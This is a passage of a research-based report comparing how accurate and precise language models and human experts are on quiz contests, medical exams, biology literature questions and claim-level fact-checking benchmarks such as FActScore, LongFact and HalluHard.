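In these contests, the agents got more bonus questions right than the people did, but their buzzes were wrong more often (29.4% against 20.0%). This is the clearest example from a quiz of greater breadth alongside lower reliability, although the contest format complicates both comparisons. The people's first answers on bonuses did not count toward the score, and they knew that help was coming, so they had little reason to think hard. On tossups, precision depends partly on timing, because a player who buzzes early has heard only the hard clues. People answered 17.9% of the tossups before any agent had buzzed. If the agents generally buzzed earlier, some of their extra errors came from answering on harder clues.

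Teams could also mute an agent, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game but left its suggestions available on bonuses. One team did so after an agent answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and that together these eight gained 79% of what they could have with perfect foresight. These estimates are uncertain because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the agent had not buzzed. Still, they suggest that the agents' knowledge was useful even when they buzzed badly.

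People used that knowledge well on the bonuses. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% if they had chosen the better of the two agents' answers on every question. Teams missed a right suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where they had started with a wrong answer, and replaced a right answer with an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where that could have happened.

Teams did worst when one agent repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. They failed to switch in 64.5% of these cases, though there were only 31. Agents also sometimes misled people. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* (2025) describes a question whose answer was Luxembourg City. Teams that had been discussing Luxembourg moved toward the agents' suggestions, Bonn and Brussels.

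The agents' stated confidence helped little when people had to choose between conflicting answers. Teams that relied on it were right only slightly more than half the time, compared with about nine times in ten when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject. The first figure is rough because only about a dozen choices were based mainly on confidence. But a poor result was likely, since the agents came from different builders and may have used the confidence scale differently.

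### QANTA 2026

The 2026 competition added images, such as maps and artworks, to the clues. The QANTA (2026) competition page lists live tournaments on June 27 and 28 but not their results. The QANTA (2026) leaderboard has scores from replaying the recorded buzzes of human players. A system earns 1 point if it buzzes with a right answer before the person does, loses half a point if it buzzes first with a wrong one, and gets nothing if it stays silent.

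*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the system with the highest overall score. Its tossup agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The scoring again implies a threshold of 33%, but the agent buzzed only when its stated confidence was at least 90%. On a small set of practice questions, every buzz at that cut-off was right. In the official evaluation, the agent buzzed on 94.2% of the questions and was right 72.5% of the time.

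If the agent had been well calibrated, at least 90% of those buzzes would have been right. Das and Provath found that lower cut-offs produced many more errors, so the strict cut-off made sense for an overconfident model. But it was not clearly the best policy, since another entrant's tossup agent scored 0.246 points per question, slightly more than their agent's 0.238.

The leaderboard's bonus scores measure how much a system helps GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model that stands in for a human player. The scores therefore cannot be compared with the 2025 results for human teams, and they don't show whether people would accept the right suggestions and reject the wrong ones.

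None of these contests is known to have included a frontier model from 2026. The GRACE matches used models from 2024 or earlier, the 2025 teams had agents built on the models of that time, and the winning QANTA 2026 system ran on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. The best current models may well be better at deciding when to buzz, since precision on AA-Omniscience has risen sharply since November 2025. But precision on short written questions may not carry over to a race, where a player who waits for another clue can lose the question.

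## Tests against scientists, doctors and medical students

Good quiz players are unusual experts because they know something about many subjects. Three other studies compared language models with people trained in the field being tested: medical students, a small group of doctors and students, and biology researchers. Each study included a "don't know" option, so in principle each could measure precision as well as accuracy. The studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have done much better on medical exams.

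### ChatGPT and the German progress test

Medical students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland take a progress test from Berlin's Charité hospital twice a year. Like the Dutch test, it has 200 questions at the level of a graduate. In *ChatGPT in medical school*, Friederichs, Friederichs and März (2023) pasted the 400 questions from both tests of the 2021–22 academic year into ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. They gave it no instructions about guessing. They left out five responses they could not classify, and ChatGPT got 65.5% of the rest right.

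This table compares ChatGPT with the students. The last two columns were calculated from the published averages.

| Year of study | Average share correct | Students who scored below ChatGPT (estimate) | Wrong answers per 100 questions that would match ChatGPT's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | over 99% | 9 |
| 2 | 26.9% | over 99% | 14 |
| 3 | 37.1% | 97% | 20 |
| 4 | 45.9% | 86% | 24 |
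| 5 | 52.7% | 76% | 28 |
| 6 | 60.7% | 60% | 32 |

The third column assumes that scores in each year follow a bell curve. Friederichs and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between ChatGPT and students only in the first three years. But they compared ChatGPT with the spread of individual students' scores, so their result shows that 65.5% would be an unremarkable score for one fourth-year student, not that the average fourth-year student did as well as ChatGPT.

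ChatGPT never chose "don't know," so its accuracy and precision were both 65.5%. The students' precision is unknown, because the published averages don't separate wrong answers from blanks. Sixth-year students got 60.7% right on average, so their precision could be anywhere from 60.7% to 100%. They would have matched ChatGPT's precision with about 32 wrong answers and 7 blanks per 100 questions.

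First-year students almost certainly left many questions blank. According to *Der Progress Test Medizin*, a German description of the test, 97% of the questions have four or five options. Guessing at random on every question would have produced 20% to 25% correct answers, more than the 18% that first-years got.

### How often medical students and doctors are wrong

Friederichs and colleagues give no figures for the students' wrong answers, but other tests give some indication. In 2013, 469 students at eight German medical schools took a different progress test and were told not to guess. Wagener, Möltner and colleagues (2015), in *Development of a competency-based formative progress test with student-generated MCQs*, report that first-year students answered 22% of the questions correctly and sixth-year students 67%. More advanced students left fewer questions blank and gave slightly more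 wrong answers, but wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they gave.

*Informed consent for surgery*, a study of more than 2,500 medical students in Berlin, breaks down the answers to individual legal questions. The last two columns were calculated from the first two.

| Question and semester | Right | "Don't know" or blank | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, semester 1 | 12% | 62% | 26% | 32% |
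| First question, semester 10 | 52% | 18% | 30% | 63% |
| Second question, semester 1 | 20% | 67% | 13% | 60% |
| Second question, semester 10 | 71% | 22% | 7% | 91% |

Students near the end of their fifth year were about as precise on one question as ChatGPT was on the whole test, and far more precise on the other. The results show that students make plenty of errors even when they are free to abstain, and that beginners abstain on most of what they don't know. But two questions about law can't show how students would do on 400 questions about medicine.

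*An exploratory study into the impact and acceptability* found that Dutch trainee gynecologists, who take their own yearly progress test, got 25% to 30% of questions wrong throughout training. As they advanced, they left fewer questions blank and got more right. If the German students got the same share of questions wrong, sixth-years were right in 67% to 71% of the answers they gave, slightly more often than ChatGPT, and first-years in about 40%. This is a rough guess, since the trainees were qualified doctors answering different questions.

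The German test can also penalize errors. At Innsbruck, the score is right answers minus wrong ones, according to *Der PTM wird ab Feber 2019 online durchgeführt*, a notice to students. By that rule, ChatGPT would have scored 31 out of 100. The average first- or second-year student gave fewer than 31 right answers, so would have scored lower even with no errors. The average sixth-year would have scored higher than ChatGPT if they had given fewer than 30 wrong answers.

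Some students don't try hard, because they don't need a particular score to pass. AG Progress Test Medizin, the group that runs the test, classed 1,611 of 11,642 attempts in summer 2022 as not serious (*Ergebnisse des Progress Test Medizin vom SoSe 2022*). If the averages used for the comparison with ChatGPT include such attempts, they understate what students know.

Practicing doctors did much better than students on questions from an earlier edition. In *Spontaneously retrievable knowledge of German general practitioners depending on time since graduation*, Zupanic, Kreuer and colleagues (2020) gave 60 of these questions to 161 general practitioners and internists at professional meetings in 2010 and 2011. The doctors had graduated an average of 23 years earlier. They averaged 50.0 right answers, 6.5 wrong answers and 3.5 "don't know" responses, which gives an accuracy of 83% and a precision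 of 88%.

That precision is well above ChatGPT's 65.5%, but the questions were different. Zupanic and colleagues chose questions that 40% to 80% of test-takers at graduate level could answer, which excluded the hardest. The doctors were also volunteers and may have been keener than most. Even so, about 1 in 9 of their answers was wrong, and 22% of the doctors never chose "don't know." The researchers suggest that doctors may have answered more boldly than they would with a real patient because errors on the test had no consequences.

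### Newer models on medical exams

By early 2025, three free chatbots could answer more than 90% of questions correctly on the same kind of test. Meyer, Karay and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, gave them the 200 questions of the October 2024 progress test. DeepSeek-R1 got 96% right, Gemini 2.0 Flash 94% and o3-mini 92.5%. Students of all years averaged 35%.

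Meyer and colleagues marked every response as right or wrong, so the chatbots' precision equals their accuracy. The students' errors are again unknown, but they hardly affect the comparison. A student with 35 right answers per 100 questions could match o3-mini's precision only by making fewer than 3 errors, and DeepSeek-R1's only by making no more than 1 or 2. The average student is very unlikely to be that careful, so the chatbots were probably well ahead on both accuracy and precision.

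The comparison favored the chatbots in one way. Their web browsing was switched on and the questions were four months old, so they might have looked up some of the answers. Their remaining errors could be hard to spot. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both gave a diagnosis that was not among the options and explained it plausibly.

*When AI models take the exam* (Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues, 2025), a Spanish study, compared five models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, with 442 results from third- and fourth-year students on final exams in four courses. Each question had four options, and a wrong answer lost 0.25 or 0.33 points, depending on the course. The models averaged 8.75 out of 10 and the students 5.76.

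The models answered every question, although they were told about the penalty and instructed to leave out any answer they were unsure of. Answering everything was reasonable because they were also told to maximize their score, and with four options and penalties this small, even blind guessing doesn't lower the expected score. The exams were therefore a poor test of whether a model would abstain when errors are heavily penalized.

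Because the models answered every question, we can convert their scores back into accuracy. In infectious diseases, where the penalty was 0.25, the models averaged 9.43, so they got about 95% of the questions right. The students averaged 4.28. If they made no errors, their accuracy was 43% and their precision 100%. If they answered everything, both were 54%. The models knew more of the answers, but the students' precision is almost as uncertain here as it is with the German averages.

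### EBMQA and its six human test-takers

People were ahead on both measures in a test of medical statistics. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2025) introduced EBMQA, a set of 105,222 multiple-choice questions. The researchers generated it automatically from a database that the company Kahun compiled from more than 50,000 medical papers. Most of the questions ask which range a number falls in. In the preprint, *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical vs. Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2024), one example asks how strongly a rare clotting-factor deficiency is associated with blood clots in the veins of the brain. The options are "high" (more than 42% of cases), "medium" (5% to 42%), "low" (less than 5%) and "I do not know."

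Two physicians and four medical students answered 100 numerical questions. They first answered with an "I do not know" option available, then had to guess wherever they had chosen it. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 answered the same questions four times with the option and four times without it, with the answer choices in different orders.

| 100 numerical questions | Precision when free to abstain | Accuracy when forced to answer |
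|---|---|---|
| Six people | 82.3% | 78.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4 | 55.8% | 53.3% |

Avnat and colleagues call both measures "accuracy," but the first leaves out "I do not know" responses. The people scored 18 or 19 points higher than Claude 3 Opus on each measure. Always choosing the most common answer would have got 47% right, only a little less than GPT-4 did.

The two human scores also show roughly how often people abstained. If they first answered a share c of the questions, and a share g of their later guesses was right, then

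0.782 = 0.823c + g(1 − c)

With blind guesses among three ranges, g is one-third and c is about 92%. Even if every guess had been wrong, c would have been only 95%. So the six people abstained on at least 5 questions in 100, and probably about 8. Since they answered most of the questions, their high precision did not come from answering only a few easy ones.

Six people are a very small sample, and four of them had not yet qualified, although Avnat and colleagues call the whole group "medical experts." All six were between 28 and 35, had trained in Israel, and took part without pay. In describing the test, Avnat and colleagues don't say whether participants could look anything up. The group's lead over the models on 100 questions is too large for luck to easily explain, but it doesn't show how well doctors in general would do.

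Kahun, which employed 11 of the 15 researchers, also has a commercial interest in a poor result for general-purpose chatbots, because it makes a diagnostic tool from the same database. The database also supplied the answer key. Its typical values set the boundaries between the ranges, and few doctors would have a reason to know whether a figure is above or below 42%. But the people's high score suggests that the key mostly makes sense to someone with medical training.

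### How GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differed on EBMQA

Avnat and colleagues also gave the two models 22,000 numerical questions. The last two columns here were calculated from the published counts. (A table in the 2025 article has some of these figures in the wrong cells, but its text agrees with the preprint.)

| 22,000 numerical questions | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
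| Claude 3 Opus | 63.7% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 | 96.4% | 56.7% | 54.7% | 41.7% |

GPT-4 had much higher accuracy, giving far more right answers than Claude 3 Opus, but Claude 3 Opus had higher precision. The reported "accuracy" figures, 61.3% for Claude 3 Opus and 56.7% for GPT-4, are precision, so they don't show that Claude 3 Opus knew more of the answers. The two models would tie if each wrong answer lost about 0.92 points, so they would score almost the same with a one-point penalty.

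Claude 3 Opus seems to have chosen somewhat well which questions to skip. On the 13,867 questions that both models answered, it got 61.2% right and GPT-4 got 59.5%. On the questions that GPT-4 answered and Claude 3 Opus skipped, GPT-4 got 51.5% right. More than half of Claude 3 Opus's lead in precision therefore came from skipping questions that were hard for GPT-4 too.

Claude 3 Opus probably favored the middle range, so some of its right answers may reflect that tendency instead of knowledge. It answered 81% of questions correctly when the middle range was correct, compared with 47% when the low range was correct and 37% when the high range was. The middle range is correct for about half the questions of this kind. GPT-4 did worse when the middle range was correct, answering 48% of those questions correctly, compared with 64% for each of the other ranges.

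### LitQA2 and the biologists

On questions about recent research papers, PaperQA2 was about as accurate as the people tested and considerably more precise (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024, *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*). PaperQA2 uses language models to search for scientific papers, pick out relevant passages and answer from them. It went through an average of 14.5 papers per question.

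The LitQA2 test has 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent papers. The question writers looked for findings that appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. Anyone taking the test can answer "insufficient information."

Nine people who had or were working toward a PhD in biology or a related science each answered a subset of the questions. They had up to a week for each quiz and could use the internet and their institutions' journal subscriptions. The researchers asked them not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT but had no way to enforce this.

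| LitQA2 | Accuracy | Precision | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | 85.2% | 77% | 11% |
| Nine biologists | 67.7% | 73.8% | 92% | 24% |

The last two columns were calculated from the first two and are approximate, partly because "insufficient information" was the right answer to some of the questions. The small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the difference in precision was statistically significant.

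Unlike in the ten-field exam, the people here answered more questions than the machine. Per 100 questions, the biologists gave about 14 more answers than PaperQA2, with 2 more right and 12 or 13 more wrong. PaperQA2 would outscore them if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.14 points.

### What an error cost the biologists

The biologists had little reason to abstain. They received $3 to $6 for each question they completed, plus a bonus for each correct answer. The bonus equaled the base payment if they scored at least 80% overall, half the base payment if they scored between 60% and 80%, and $1 if they scored below 60%. Skarlinski and colleagues describe no deduction for wrong answers.

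If the overall score was the share of all questions answered correctly, a wrong answer counted the same as an abstention, so a biologist who was unsure of an answer would have had good reason to guess. A lucky guess could be worth a lot of money near a bonus threshold. On a 20-question quiz with a base payment of $6, 15 right answers earned a bonus of $45 and 16 earned $96.

PaperQA2's prompt instead told the language model to answer from the passages it had found and to reply "I cannot answer" if they were insufficient. The designers could also adjust the balance between accuracy and precision by changing the number of passages given to the model. Precision was highest with 15 passages and accuracy with 5.

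The payment scheme may explain much of the gap. If the biologists had withheld their 20 least certain answers per 100 questions, and a third of those were right, they would have been left with about 61 right answers and 11 wrong ones. Their precision would have been 85%, the same as PaperQA2's, and their accuracy 5 points lower than its accuracy. If they could recognize their errors better than that, they might have matched it on both. How well people judge their own answers varies too much between tests to say which is more likely. When radiology residents were free to abstain, the answers they withheld were about as accurate as coin tosses, but the A/B-testing experts were no more accurate when they felt confident.

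### How firm is the LitQA2 result?

The biologists gave 266 answers to the 248 questions, so most questions got only one answer. Each person's score is based on about 30 answers, so luck could move it by several points. Some scores in a third round of quizzes were above 90%. The researchers found that websites had copied some of the questions from a public repository, so the answers could be found with a Google search. They excluded the affected answers.

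PaperQA2 had an advantage of its own, because the researchers used LitQA2 while designing the system. To check whether they had fitted it too closely to the test, they wrote 101 of the 248 questions after finishing most of the engineering. Accuracy was about the same on the new questions, but precision differed, as this comparison of three versions of the system shows.

| Language model used | Precision on 147 older questions | Precision on 101 newer questions |
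|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.9% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.3% | 81.8% |

The newer questions may have been harder, and the margins of error on them are wide (6 points either way for Claude 3 Opus). But precision is the measure on which PaperQA2 beat people, and about 82% is probably a better estimate of its precision on unseen questions than 85%. That would still be higher than the biologists' 73.8%.

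An earlier version of the system had a precision of 76.5%, already slightly higher than the biologists', but an accuracy of only 36.7%. It answered about half the questions. Better searching and reading therefore mainly increased the number of questions the system could answer, and improved precision less.

The system answered multiple-choice questions with high precision but was less precise on a more open task. Skarlinski and colleagues also used it to look for contradictions in the literature. It checked 3,180 claims from 93 biology papers and flagged about 7% as contradicted by other work. Experts who read its reasoning agreed with 70 of 100 sampled contradictions. They were no more likely to agree with the ones it had rated strongest, so a higher cut-off would not have improved agreement. When experts judged 30 claims from the same passages without seeing the system's reasoning, they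 agreed with it 60% of the time and with one another 76% of the time.

### Why the results point in different directions

Each study has a different side in front, and they differ in several other ways as well.

| | Higher accuracy | Higher precision | Could the machine look things up? | Did errors cost the people anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German progress test, year 6 | ChatGPT, slightly | Unknown | No | Points, where schools deducted them |
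| EBMQA, 100 questions | People | People | No | No penalty described |
| LitQA2 | About equal | PaperQA2 | Yes | No deduction described |

Search supplies facts a model hasn't learned, and failing to find a relevant passage is a sign that the model should abstain. On LitQA2, models without search had lower accuracy and precision than all but one of the systems with it. Search therefore helps explain why PaperQA2 was more precise than the chatbots that answered from memory, but it doesn't by itself explain why PaperQA2 was more precise than the biologists, who could search too.

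The incentives probably explain part of that difference, and they make the human figures hard to compare across studies. A biologist who guessed to earn a bonus, a student who lost a point for each error and an unpaid volunteer would have had different reasons to answer or abstain, even with the same knowledge. None of the three studies tested the same people under more than one scoring rule, so they don't show how much people's precision depended on the rule. EBMQA came closest by making people guess on the questions where they had abstained.

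The choice of people matters at least as much. Sixth-year students got more than three times as many questions right as first-years on the same German test, so ChatGPT could look far better than "medical students" or only slightly better, depending on their year. Few of the biologists can have read the papers that LitQA2 asked about, so the test measured how well they could find and read unfamiliar research in a limited time. A biologist answering questions about her own recent papers would presumably have been right almost every time.

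Finally, the facts tested differ in how often they appear in print. Many textbooks cover much of what is in a progress test, which helps a model that learns from repetition. An EBMQA question may depend on a percentage from a handful of papers, though a doctor who has seen many patients may roughly know the right range without having read any of them. Ideally, a LitQA2 answer appears in only one paper. Kalai and colleagues' argument about one-off facts implies that a model working from memory should do worst on questions like these, where search also helps most.

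## Fact-checks of long answers and of human-written texts

A paragraph in a chatbot reply, article or encyclopedia entry usually mixes true statements with false ones, and so do many single sentences. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. A checker therefore needs a unit smaller than the sentence to measure precision in running text.

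### From paragraphs to claims

Fact-checks usually score a text claim by claim, where a claim is a short statement that carries one piece of information. A checker splits the text into claims, looks each one up in a trusted source, and calculates the text's precision, which is the share of its claims that are supported. A writer who leaves out a doubtful claim is in effect abstaining on it, but the checker can't see the omission as a grader can see a blank on an exam.

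The result of a fact-check depends partly on how finely the checker splits the text. Perplexity AI, a search engine built on a language model, wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25, 2023. According to Wikipedia, he became one in November 2020. The sentence's precision is 0% if the checker counts it as one claim, and 50% if the checker counts the citizenship and the date separately.

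Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their score: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the score, repeats these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet the first and third. The second is made for convenience, since a wrong cause of death usually matters more than a wrong middle name.

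### FActScore in 2023

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Paid annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last column was calculated from the two before it.

| 2023 | Requests answered | Claims per biography | Supported | Supported claims per biography |
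|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26 | 42.5% | 11 |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 35 | 58.3% | 20 |
| Perplexity AI | 90.7% | 41 | 71.5% | 29 |

Precision depended heavily on how famous the person was. ChatGPT's fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for those who appear least often. All three systems also made more errors toward the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because writers usually put common facts such as nationality first, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones.

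Perplexity AI scored 71.5%, though it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. The score counted irrelevant claims as failures, and Perplexity AI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant claims, its precision would have been about 85%.

Many of the remaining failures were not clearly false either. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another 7 concerned things, such as a film role, that the relevant page would probably have mentioned if they were true. The other 10 were opinions, irrelevant remarks, annotators' mistakes and one case where Wikipedia was wrong.

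Checking a single biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built automatic graders. The best came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but a grader can get the average right while misjudging many individual claims. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but its averages were less accurate for two of the three systems because most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support. The smaller model's mistakes went in both directions and largely canceled out.

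### When a longer answer has more truths and a lower share of them

Suppose two writers answer the same question. The first makes 20 claims, of which 19 are true. The second makes 60, of which 48 are true. The longer answer contains 29 more true claims and 11 more false ones, and its precision is 80% instead of 95%. By the earlier formula, the break-even penalty is 29 ÷ 11, or about 2.6, so the longer answer is better only for a reader who thinks a false claim does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as a true one does good.

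Wei, Yang and colleagues tried to reward both qualities in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed answers, and SAFE, an automatic checker. SAFE uses a language model to extract claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a Google query and uses the short extracts that come back to write the next one. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

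The scoring rule then combines precision with a target number of facts, K. If an answer makes n claims and S of them are supported, then

precision = S ÷ n

recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. As long as S is no more than K, it simplifies to

F1@K = 2S ÷ (n + K)

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
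| True claims | 19 | 48 |
| False claims | 1 | 12 |
| Precision | 95% | 80% |
| F1@20 | 95% | 89% |
| F1@64 | 45% | 77% |

The short answer scores higher if the reader wants 20 facts and much lower if the reader wants 64. Choosing K, the number of facts wanted, is therefore a value judgment much like choosing a penalty for false claims, although the penalty it implies is lenient. Until an answer reaches K true claims, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score. This threshold is about 23% for the short answer with a target of 64, and it can never exceed 50%. Once the answer has K true claims, more of them don't improve recall, so a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the existing claims are on average.

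Scores for models from 2024 show how much the rule can favor length. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the best F1@64, at 95.0. These averages and GPT-4 Turbo's F1@178 of 66.4 imply that Haiku gave roughly 39 supported facts per answer and GPT-4 Turbo roughly 92. GPT-4 Turbo's precision must have been at least about 90%, so its answers were much longer than Haiku's but only slightly less reliable.

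### Claims in ordinary ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports claim-level checks of answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, with web browsing switched on. A language model with web access checked the answers for major and minor errors. The figures here come from the card's chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, except for the estimates of wrong claims per reply, which were calculated from that chart.

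| August 2025 | True claims per reply | Share of claims wrong | Wrong claims per reply (estimate) | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 7.7 | 12.7% | 1.1 | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.2 | 4.5% | 0.3 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 12.9% | 1.0 | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 5.9 | 9.6% | 0.6 | 11.6% |

In both pairs, the older model made more true claims per reply but got a larger share of its claims wrong. OpenAI's o3 made 0.5 more true claims per reply than gpt-5-thinking and about 0.8 more false ones, so its replies were better only for someone who thinks a false claim does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good. The case for gpt-5-main over GPT-4o is weaker. It made about 0.4 fewer false claims per reply but also 0.9 fewer true ones, so its replies were better only for someone who thinks a false claim does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a true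 one does good.

The grader is a weak point. People who independently judged the claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time, and a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the 4.5% error rate being measured. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed. That may well be true, but OpenAI was evaluating its own grader on its own models.

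OpenAI also ran prompts from LongFact and FActScore. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking got about 1% or less of its claims wrong (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Without browsing, it got 3.7% of its claims in biographies wrong (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). This is a big improvement on 2023, though part of it may come from a difference in checking, since OpenAI's grader could search the whole web for support, while the original annotators had only Wikipedia.

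### HalluHard

The same gpt-5-thinking model failed on 65% of a harder test, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three replies. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim.

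For the first three subjects, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions and checked up to five cited claims per reply, or at most 1,500 per subject. Their checker, also a language model, searches for the cited work, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In programming, the researchers instead counted the replies that contained any invented package, function or option.

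| Share that failed | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming (replies) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
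| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

The models in this test all date from 2025, and newer ones have come out since. The average combines shares of claims with shares of whole replies, so the results for each subject are more informative.

One model was wrong in about 1% of its claims on one test and failed on 65% of another, partly because the questions differ. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, whereas the LongFact and FActScore prompts ask about people and topics that are well covered online. A larger reason is probably that the tests define failure differently. OpenAI's grader checked whether a claim was true, while Fan and colleagues checked, under strict rules, whether the cited source supported it. In the legal version, a claim fails if the source only partly supports it or if the citation gives the wrong year or page number,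 even if the claim states the law correctly.

Web search mostly fixed the problem of missing or wrongly described sources. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited such a source for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it. But even with search, 29.5% of its claims included something the source didn't support, as did 51.6% of GPT-5.2 thinking's. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one answer includes the claim that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge," but the paper that introduced the test requires answers that don't change over time. Since the paper is real, a reader would have to read it to notice the error.

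Some of the gap between the two models may come from their choice of sources. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited research papers more often. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model that cites an easily read summary may look more reliable on this test than one that cites the original study.

In the three subjects with citations, failures became more common in later replies, partly because models repeated earlier errors. On the research questions, 3.7% to 20.5% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, failures became less common, perhaps because follow-up questions there tend to be narrower.

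Extra reasoning sometimes made answers longer without making them more reliable. On the legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 1,184 checkable claims at low effort, of which 46.2% failed, and 1,454 at high effort, of which 44.8% failed. The high-effort answers contained about 170 more supported claims and about 100 more unsupported ones.

Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims from each reply prevents models from raising their scores by writing less. This method keeps long replies from dominating the results, but it doesn't reward completeness, so a model that wrote only five safe claims per reply would score very well.

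The checker's verdicts are reasonably close to people's. Two postgraduate students spent about 10 hours checking 10 replies containing over 120 claims. They agreed on whether the source supported the content for 92.5% of the claims, and the checker matched their joint verdict on 87.9%. SAFE matched it on 81.8%, partly because it uses only short search extracts and can miss a passage deep in a paper. The checker's 12% error rate is too small to explain failure rates of 30% or more, though it could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

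In a separate experiment on when models decline to answer, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented things, such as Mount Everbriar, and some about real but obscure artworks and papers. The models usually recognized the inventions and declined to answer. They guessed more often about the obscure items, possibly because they had seen traces of them in training. They also abstained much more on these short questions than in the long replies. Leaving a claim out of a reply of several paragraphs with references seems to be harder for a model than answering "I don't know" to a single question.

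### Full Fact's daily questions

Asking a chatbot a question once doesn't show whether its answer would be the same the next day. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day. For its first results, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it ran the questions for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

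The markers used five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, whether information was up to date, consistency over time, and balance on civic questions. The chatbots were accurate and reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer. Chatbots differed in how openly they attributed claims to sources, and they sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current.

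When a chatbot confidently presents an old figure as current, the reader has no reason to check it. Several chatbots also gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such errors are hard to score claim by claim, because a sentence about voter ID may be true of England but false of Scotland, and the mistake is the missing qualification. A chatbot can raise its precision by omitting doubtful claims, but a true claim can become false if its caveat is omitted.

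Full Fact's five criteria don't produce a single share of true claims, and 22 questions about British public life would be too few to estimate one for chatbots in general. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* also reports that chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims in an earlier trial in 2026. That count doesn't provide such an estimate either, and how high it is depends on how many answers the chatbots gave.

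### WikiCrow and Wikipedia

The expert in the invented exam was almost never wrong when she chose to answer. Fact-checkers can test whether people who write about a subject they know are really that reliable, the same way they test chatbots.

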